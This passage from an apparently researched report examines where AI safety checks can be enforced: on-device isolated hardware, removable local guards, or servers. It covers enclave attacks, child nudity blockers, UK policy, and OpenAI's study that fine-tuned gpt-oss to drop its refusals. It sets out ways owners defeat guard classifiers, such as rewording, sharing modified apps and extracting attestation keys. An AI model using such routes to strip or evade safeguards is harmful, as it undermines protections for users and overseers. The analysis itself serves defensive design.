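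These blocks can be small and scattered, so the phone doesn't need to clear one large area. ASGARD, which Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe, uses this method on existing Arm phone chips and extends the protection to the chip's accelerators. FlexServe combines the two approaches by running the model program in TrustZone while a hypervisor protects most of its memory and the NPU. It produced the first word about 10 times faster than a plain TrustZone version and 2.4 times faster than a version with several of the same improvements. Other programs kept 97.2% of their normal speed.

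Wang and colleagues considered this approach and rejected it. In their tests, the second lookup slowed ordinary apps by 2% on average and by up to 9.8%. They argue that this slowdown lasts as long as the protection is on, whereas TZ-LLM slows other apps only when the model starts. FlexServe turns the second lookup off when no protected model is working, but Wang and colleagues point out that the phone must then erase the protected memory and load the model again next time. The better choice probably depends on how often the owner uses the model.

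A hypervisor also has to block hardware that reads memory directly, like the cards game cheaters use, because the second lookup doesn't control those reads by itself.

| Arrangement | Example | Reported cost | Difficulty for a safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in TrustZone | TZ-LLM | First word 5.2% to 28.3% later | Needs large unbroken blocks of memory |
| Some layers in TrustZone | ArrowCloak | About 41% of running time spent restoring results | Owner can see and alter the part outside |
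| Memory protected by a hypervisor | FlexServe | Other programs slow by about 3% | Hypervisor must also control every other route to memory |

Ordinary app developers can't easily use any of these yet. Huang and colleagues found no widely adopted software for running models in protected hardware across different phones, chips and model formats.

### An owner with laboratory equipment

In many isolation designs, the assumed attacker is hostile software. Wu and colleagues assume that the phone starts with a genuine operating system, which malware may take over later. Wang and colleagues also consider a curious owner, but they exclude physical attacks because TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory. Someone who could read the phone's memory chips directly might therefore find the decrypted weights there. GuardiaNN, an earlier system, reduces this risk by keeping the model encrypted in main memory and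 decrypting it only inside the protected part of the chip.

Server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt protected memory, but three academic attacks in 2025 showed that this isn't enough to stop someone with physical access. In each case, researchers defeated the isolation by attaching inexpensive equipment to the connection between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven says the hardware for its attack, Battering RAM, cost less than €50. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the figure at under $1,000 for WireTap, which extracted a key used to sign attestations.

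The third attack, TEE.fail, worked on newer servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, also put the equipment cost below $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000. They extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine and could use it to forge attestations for programs that had no protection. If a phone maker's keys were extracted this way, a server could send a model's weights to an unprotected program. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which would be hard for a stranger to get but which the machine's owner may already have.

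Both companies replied that physical attacks are outside what these products promise to prevent. Intel did not plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, though it said that a setting on newer server chips gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about the third attack. AMD said that it plans no fixes in its responses, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates for a different flaw that also required physical access. That flaw was in firmware, which a company can update. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption in its current chips through such an update.

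The companies' position is reasonable for a data centre, where guards and locked doors keep strangers away from the machines. Some services have responded to TEE.fail by checking that the hardware is in a secure location. A phone could never pass that test, because the person holding it is the one the safety check is supposed to restrain.

None of the three teams tested phones. A phone's memory is usually soldered in place and often sits on top of the processor, so it is harder to reach than a server's removable memory. But a phone that relies on TrustZone alone may not encrypt its memory. The server results can't show what an attack on a phone would cost, but they are a good reason to doubt high cost estimates that nobody has tested.

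Stronger encryption may limit how much memory the hardware can protect. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier version for personal computers had better memory encryption but supported at most 512 megabytes. Intel weakened the encryption on servers to support up to a terabyte. The compressed Llama Guard would have fit within the older limit, but most chat models would not have fit alongside it.

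### Mistakes and other models

Isolation guarantees that the guard's verdict takes effect, even when the verdict is wrong. A guard that misses 10% of harmful requests still misses 10% of them inside protected hardware. If the owner can reword a request and each version has an independent 10% chance of getting past the guard, twenty attempts give an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. In practice the attempts wouldn't be fully independent, since a guard that blocks one version will often block the next.

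Protected hardware can help a little here if it has storage that the owner can't reset. The environment could count blocked requests and pause after five, which would reduce the chance to 41%. Obfuscation alone can't enforce such a limit. But the limit could also lock honest owners out of their own assistant if the guard wrongly blocked innocent requests, such as questions about snooker.

Isolation also has no effect on models outside the environment. The owner can install an open-weight model with its refusals removed and run it in an ordinary app. To prevent this, the phone would have to block every program its maker hadn't approved and check the approved ones for unguarded models, and the owner could still run the model on a laptop.

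### The dispute over locked devices

A locked device runs only software that its maker allows, and the owner can't change this. Some locking is essential to isolation, because an owner who could replace the firmware or the hypervisor could read everything they are meant to protect. Locking also protects owners who don't want to remove a check, because a locked phone is harder for malware to take over and a scammer can't talk its owner into turning off protections that are locked on. It also makes it much easier for a developer to enforce rules on casual owners.

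Closed hardware can also weaken security. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), which Google commissioned, compares closed AI hardware with designs that let users choose their own provider. It warns that people with closed devices depend on one company to find and fix flaws, and can't switch to another product while they wait, whereas an office might change browsers if one had a serious flaw. If everyone has the same software, one flaw also affects everyone. NCC Group gives the example of XZ Utils, a common Linux component in which someone hid a back door in 2024. The damage was limited because many Linux systems had not adopted the affected versions.

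These arguments are by analogy, and NCC Group says it had not yet seen such problems in AI products. But the SafetyCore classifier that all Android devices share is a similar case.

Relying on protected hardware could also limit competition. NCC Group expects more competition and innovation when users can choose their AI provider. But if the strongest protection is available only inside an environment the phone maker controls, the phone maker decides which developers may use it. A rival's model that had to run outside that environment would look less safe, even if its guard were better. GrapheneOS makes a similar complaint about Google's certification of operating systems.

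Researchers would also lose access to the classifier. Guyomard and colleagues found the weakness in SafetyCore after copying its classifier from a phone. If Google had isolated it, the researchers could have tested it only by sending it pictures and observing the results, which is slower and can miss flaws. Academics discovered the 2025 attacks on servers because they could buy the machines and open them. A phone maker could give researchers special devices, but it would then choose who examined its work.

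Repairs make tamper protection difficult because a technician may open the phone and touch the same parts as an attacker. A phone that erased its keys whenever someone opened it would resist physical attacks better, but it would also erase them during a repair. Losing the keys matters much less if they unlock only a chat model, which the phone can download again after a new attestation, than if they also protect the owner's photographs.

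Much of the dispute is about how much of the device to lock. A phone maker could isolate one model and let the owner do what they like with everything else. An owner who installed a different operating system would lose access to that model but keep a working phone. People could still run an unguarded model from another source, but locking the whole phone wouldn't prevent that either, as long as they can use laptops. If the isolated model has a dangerous ability that no free model has, isolating it would provide most of the benefit of locking the whole phone, and owners would give up much less.

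## What a local check can guarantee, and to whom

A phone's owner may be able to remove a check that a child using the same phone can't. The table compares three designs: a plain local check in an app or operating system, an isolated local check that runs with its chat model inside protected hardware, and server-side enforcement. "Guaranteed" means that the check takes effect as long as the hardware and operating system work as their makers intended, not that its verdict is correct.

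| Person | Plain local check | Isolated local check | Server-side enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative owner | Guaranteed: the check runs on an unaltered phone, even offline. Costlier: tampering by malware. Not achieved: catching what the guard misjudges. | Guaranteed: malware in the main system can't alter the check. Costlier: attacks on the hardware. Not achieved: protecting text outside the isolated area. | Guaranteed: nothing on the phone can alter the check. Costlier: misuse of a stolen account. Not achieved: offline use, or hiding text from the provider. |
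| Child or employee without root access | Guaranteed: the check stays while the administrator's restrictions hold. Costlier: getting past those restrictions. Not achieved: control over other devices. | Guaranteed: a flaw in the main system doesn't expose the check. Costlier: attacks on the hardware. Not achieved: control over other devices. | Guaranteed: the user can't alter the check. Costlier: using another account. Not achieved: control over other services. |
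| Casual owner | Guaranteed: nothing. Costlier: removal, until someone shares an easy method. Not achieved: lasting protection. | Guaranteed: root access alone doesn't remove the check. Costlier: getting the protected model's blocked answers. Not achieved: stopping the use of unguarded models. | Guaranteed: altering the app doesn't remove the check. Costlier: repeated rewording, if the server limits attempts. Not achieved: stopping the use of unguarded models. |
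| Skilled owner | Guaranteed: nothing. Costlier: finding and changing the check. Not achieved: withholding an answer. | Guaranteed: nothing against a physical attack. Costlier: reaching the weights or a blocked answer. Not achieved: stopping the use of unguarded models. | Guaranteed: a blocked answer stays on the server. Costlier: repeated rewording. Not achieved: stopping the use of unguarded models. |
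| Outsider | Guaranteed: altering one phone doesn't alter another. Costlier: getting malware onto the victim's phone. Not achieved: keeping the classifier away from someone who wants to practise on it. | Guaranteed: altering one phone doesn't alter another. Costlier: copying the classifier. Not achieved: stopping inputs that fool it. | Guaranteed: control of the victim's phone doesn't alter the check. Costlier: practising on the classifier. Not achieved: protection if someone breaks into the server. |

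Most of these differences depend on where a blocked answer is stored. A skilled owner can read it in the phone's ordinary memory, but needs a flaw or a physical attack to reach it in the isolated design. If the answer is on a server, controlling the phone doesn't give the owner access to it.

None of the three designs stops an owner from installing a different model. On a managed device, the administrator can prevent this by also deciding which other programs run.

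A check that runs on a company's own service can still be a poor one. Scripps News' *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* reports on 86 features that researchers from two American universities tested on TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. Only 35 worked as described and were realistic for children to find and use. Some of the others were hidden deep in the settings, and some didn't prevent the harm they were meant to. The companies largely disputed the findings.

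### Owners who want the check

Many people have no reason to remove a local check. The owner of a phone agent wants the check to detect when the agent is about to pay the wrong person. Apple offers adults an optional warning that helps them avoid unwanted pictures of nudity, gore or violence, and they gain nothing by tampering with it because they can turn it off in the settings.

A removable check can also help someone whose desire for a harmful answer is brief. A person in crisis who asks about self-harm may be unwilling to spend an hour altering an app, and the delay could give them time to reconsider or get help.

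### Children's phones

On a managed device, the user may dislike the check but be unable to remove it. Nudity blockers on children's phones are one example, although they screen pictures instead of text.

In August 2025, HMD announced the Fuse, a children's phone whose operating system includes HarmBlock, a nudity blocker made by the British company SafeToNet (HMD, 2025). As the phone prepares a picture for the screen, a classifier on the phone checks it and hides it if it finds nudity. HMD's *How does the HarmBlock AI function?* explains that HarmBlock can also stop the camera from capturing nudity, block websites and delete stored files.

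According to HMD's *Can the HarmBlock AI be removed or circumvented?*, the user can't uninstall the blocker or avoid it with a VPN, a service that routes internet traffic through another computer. The Independent reports that only the parent's app can turn it off. Other apps stay blocked until the parent allows them, so the child can't just install an unguarded one.

Whether HarmBlock is "tamperproof", as SafeToNet's chairman has called it, depends on more than the company's software. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, SafeToNet takes responsibility for its classifier and code but leaves the security of the operating system and firmware to the phone's manufacturer. Even a perfect classifier could have no effect if a child gained root access through a flaw in the phone.

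Apple's equivalent, Communication Safety, checks for nudity in pictures and videos that a child sends or receives. Since iOS 18, the child has needed the family's Screen Time passcode to view or send such an image, according to Apple. The phone doesn't notify Apple or the parents when it detects nudity. In an earlier security review, Apple argued that this limits the damage from false alarms, since a wrongly blocked holiday photo is annoying but doesn't lead to an accusation.

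### How accurate the blockers are

HMD's *How accurate is HarmBlock AI?* gives a weighted average accuracy of "up to 95%", from SafeToNet's own user testing. The figure doesn't separate missed nudity from false alarms. In a hypothetical case where a child sees 1,000 pictures a day, one of them explicit, a classifier that is right 95% of the time on both explicit and harmless pictures would block about 50 harmless ones a day and miss an explicit one about every 20 days.

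SafeToNet's *Accuracy, Mistakes, and Borderline Content* explains that the classifier may block pictures of people in swimwear or underwear because the company would rather overblock than let explicit pictures through. That choice is defensible for a picture on a website, but harder to justify when the same mistake could delete a child's own beach photo.

No one seems to have published an independent test of HarmBlock or any other phone-level nudity blocker. TechRadar's *It could change lives* reports that HarmBlock acted "within seconds" when a journalist tried it at the launch, but this was not a systematic test. SafeToNet's *Other Frequently Asked Questions* supports independent assessment of all such products, including whether users can circumvent them.

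The closest independent tests cover parental-control software that filters websites. AV-TEST's *Kaspersky SafeKids Parental Control Test 2026* (2026) found that one product blocked 96.6% of adult sites on Android and wrongly restricted 7.9% of age-appropriate ones. AV-Comparatives' *Parental Control Certification Test 2026* (2026) required products to block at least 95% of pornographic sites with no false alarms on child-friendly ones. Four companies submitted products, and two passed. The tests show that independent testing is practical, but website filters don't have to judge new pictures from a phone's camera.

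### The UK's plan to require blocking

In June 2026 the UK Government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* gave Apple and Google three months to block nudity across children's phones and tablets. It noted that Apple's existing detection didn't cover the camera, search or third-party messaging services. The Culture Secretary told Parliament in September, in *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, that both companies had made significant commitments, including blocking some images instead of blurring them, but that these didn't go far enough. She promised legislation.

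The UK Government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* lists the principles behind the planned law: the blocking must cover the camera and third-party apps and be on by default, and only an adult who passes an age check may turn it off. *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (November 2026), a review by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the legislation as still in preparation and raises questions about whether it is feasible and proportionate.

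The government wants to make it "impossible" for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images. A local check can't achieve that, even on a phone the child can't alter. The classifier will miss some pictures, and a child might pass the age check with an adult's help or use a laptop. It could still prevent a lot of harm. The government cites a charity's finding that 91% of online child sexual abuse reports in 2024 contained images the children had made themselves, often because someone had groomed or pressured them. A frightened child is unlikely to break into the operating system. The National Crime Agency supports device controls for this reason, but says platforms still need to restrict the features that offenders use to reach children.

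Privacy is the main objection. The government says companies must not collect any data when they block images, but The Straits Times' *Britain to make Apple, Google block nude images on kids' devices* (2026) reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch criticised the plan as a form of digital ID checks and surveillance software. Even if no picture leaves the phone, adults would have to prove their age to turn off a check they never asked for.

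A cross-party group of politicians wants to go further and have every phone, including adults' phones, block images of child sexual abuse, according to *Großbritannien plant verpflichtende Bildkontrolle auf Handys*, a German news article. This would extend the check from children who don't control their phones to offenders who do. It could still stop some casual offenders, but skilled ones could remove it, and its mistakes would affect everyone else. The article notes that the proposal doesn't specify how accurate the filter must be or what happens when it is wrong.

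### Ten million phones

A local check can work on nearly every phone and still fail on the ones that matter most. In an invented example, 10 million phones have a check, 10,000 of their owners want to remove it, and 100 of those owners know how. If each of the 100 works alone, the check stays in place on 99.999% of phones.

Now suppose that one of them shares a modified version of the app, and 40% of the other 9,900 install it. The number of altered phones is

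*S* + *f* × (*W* − *S*) = 100 + 0.4 × 9,900 = 4,060,

where *W* is the number of owners who want the check gone, *S* is the number who can remove it themselves, and *f* is the share of the rest who install the modified version. The guard still works on 99.96% of all phones, but it has gone from about 41% of those whose owners wanted to remove it.

| Situation | Share of the other 9,900 who have the modified version | Altered phones |
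|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares a modified version | 0% | 100 |
| One person shares a version | 40% | 4,060 |
| An update breaks it and a quarter of its users don't replace it | 30% | 3,070 |
| Installing it takes more effort and half of them give up | 20% | 2,080 |
| It takes more effort, and fear of malware also stops half of the rest | 10% | 1,090 |
| A trusted source offers a simple installer | 80% | 8,020 |

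Updates don't stop owners who keep an old copy of an offline model, and extra effort deters people only until someone automates the installation. Fear of malware is reasonable, since A-SIT Plus describes criminals who distribute malware inside altered apps through unofficial stores. Some owners who wanted to avoid false alarms will therefore end up with malware.

The developer can also reduce the number of people who want to remove the guard. Suppose fewer false alarms cut *W* from 10,000 to 5,000. If the same 100 people can still remove the guard themselves and 40% of the other 4,900 install an altered version, there will be 2,060 altered phones. That is slightly better than making half the potential installers give up, and it also improves the app for everyone else.

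The number of altered phones is still a poor measure of harm. Suppose that five of the 10,000 owners want help with a serious attack and that they are as skilled and as willing to install the modified version as the others. The expected number of them who get past the guard is 0.05 without sharing and about 2 with it. The second figure is probably higher in practice, because these five have a stronger motive than the rest. The other 9,990,000 owners don't want to remove the guard at all. If 1 in 10,000 of them would otherwise come to harm by following a dangerous answer, a guard that caught every such answer would protect 999 people, even if all 10,000 of the other owners altered their phones.

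### Keeping dangerous abilities on a server

The local guard is worth having for those 999 people, but the developer needs another safeguard for the five. The safest choice is to leave the most dangerous abilities out of the local model and offer them, if at all, through a server. A phone could rewrite emails itself and send advanced chemistry questions to a larger model on the server. An owner who disabled the local guard would get unfiltered answers from a model that knew little advanced chemistry.

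The developer should put the check at the point where the server returns something of value, such as an answer from the larger model. An attestation can inform the decision to return it, but A-SIT Plus advises developers to treat attestation as "a strong signal, not a proof of perfect secrecy".

A failed attestation does not prove tampering either. If attestation caught 90% of the 4,060 altered phones in the example but also failed 2% of the unaltered ones, it would flag 3,654 altered phones and about 200,000 unaltered ones. A developer who blocked every flagged phone would shut out about 55 honest owners for each person who had tampered.

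Google therefore recommends that developers first collect verdicts without acting on them and compare the results with abuse they already know about. It is also testing a feature that can recognise a phone the developer has flagged, even after the owner resets it.

### Testing a model without its safeguards

Before releasing a local model, a developer has to decide how dangerous it would be if every safeguard failed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a pair of models it was about to make public. The smaller model has about 20 billion parameters, like Apple's larger on-device model. The team concentrated on the more capable one, which has about 120 billion.

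The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first retrained the model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity and gave it tools such as a web browser.

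The usual method of counting refusals can mislead. In one test, the original model scored zero on questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After retraining, it scored above the human expert baseline. A developer who tested only the original model would have learned that its refusals worked, but not how well it could answer without them.

Overall, the retrained model was still weaker than o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company's servers. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. In tests by the biosecurity group SecureBio, the two performed about equally. Retraining barely improved the model's hacking ability, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give beginners meaningful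 help to create known threats.

The team also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that anyone could already download. The retrained version was generally the best at biology, but usually by a small margin. For example, it scored about 3 to 5 points above a DeepSeek model with web browsing on SecureBio's tests. The comparison probably overstated its lead, because the team had not retrained the rival models in the same way. They concluded that the release would add only a small risk, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

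The study is limited because OpenAI was assessing its own product, and an attacker with better data or tools might have got more out of the model. The study also found that limiting what a model learns may achieve less than developers hope. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Removing a subject completely might work better, but this result is a reason to test the finished model rather than rely on filtering.

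The conclusion also applies only to the models of 2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach the "High" level if progress continued, so developers have to repeat the assessment for each release. Hossain and colleagues published tests in 2026 that removed most refusals from 21 open-weight models. These tests give other developers a common method for the first part of the assessment.

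### What moving the check to a server costs

A check on a server is harder to remove, but the user has to send the server whatever it checks. For a chat model, that may include questions about an illness or a divorce. The provider could promise to delete the text after checking it, but the user would have to trust that promise. Someone who broke into the server could also read the text before the provider deleted it.

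If a server must approve every answer, the assistant also cannot be used offline. It would stop working on a plane, or in a remote area where someone may most need to ask how to purify water. Even with a connection, each answer would take longer.

Whether central control benefits users is harder to judge. A provider can correct a faulty server check for everyone within minutes, while an offline phone keeps its old check. But the provider can just as quickly start blocking a new subject, perhaps because a government has demanded it. Keeping the check on the phone doesn't fully prevent this, because a law can also dictate what a local check blocks, as the UK's plan shows. An owner who can remove the check has some protection against such a demand, which is one reason to be wary of making every local check impossible to remove.

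If the local model can do little that a freely downloadable one can't, moving the check to a server would expose millions of private conversations and prevent almost no additional harm. A removable check that protects cooperative owners from accidents may then be enough.

This argument has two limits. A model that comes with the phone is easier to use than one the owner has to find and install, so it could enable some casual misuse even if it is no more capable. Small increases can also add up. If each new open model scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous biology, no single release changes much, but the tenth is 30 points above the starting point. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as how much it adds to what people can already download.
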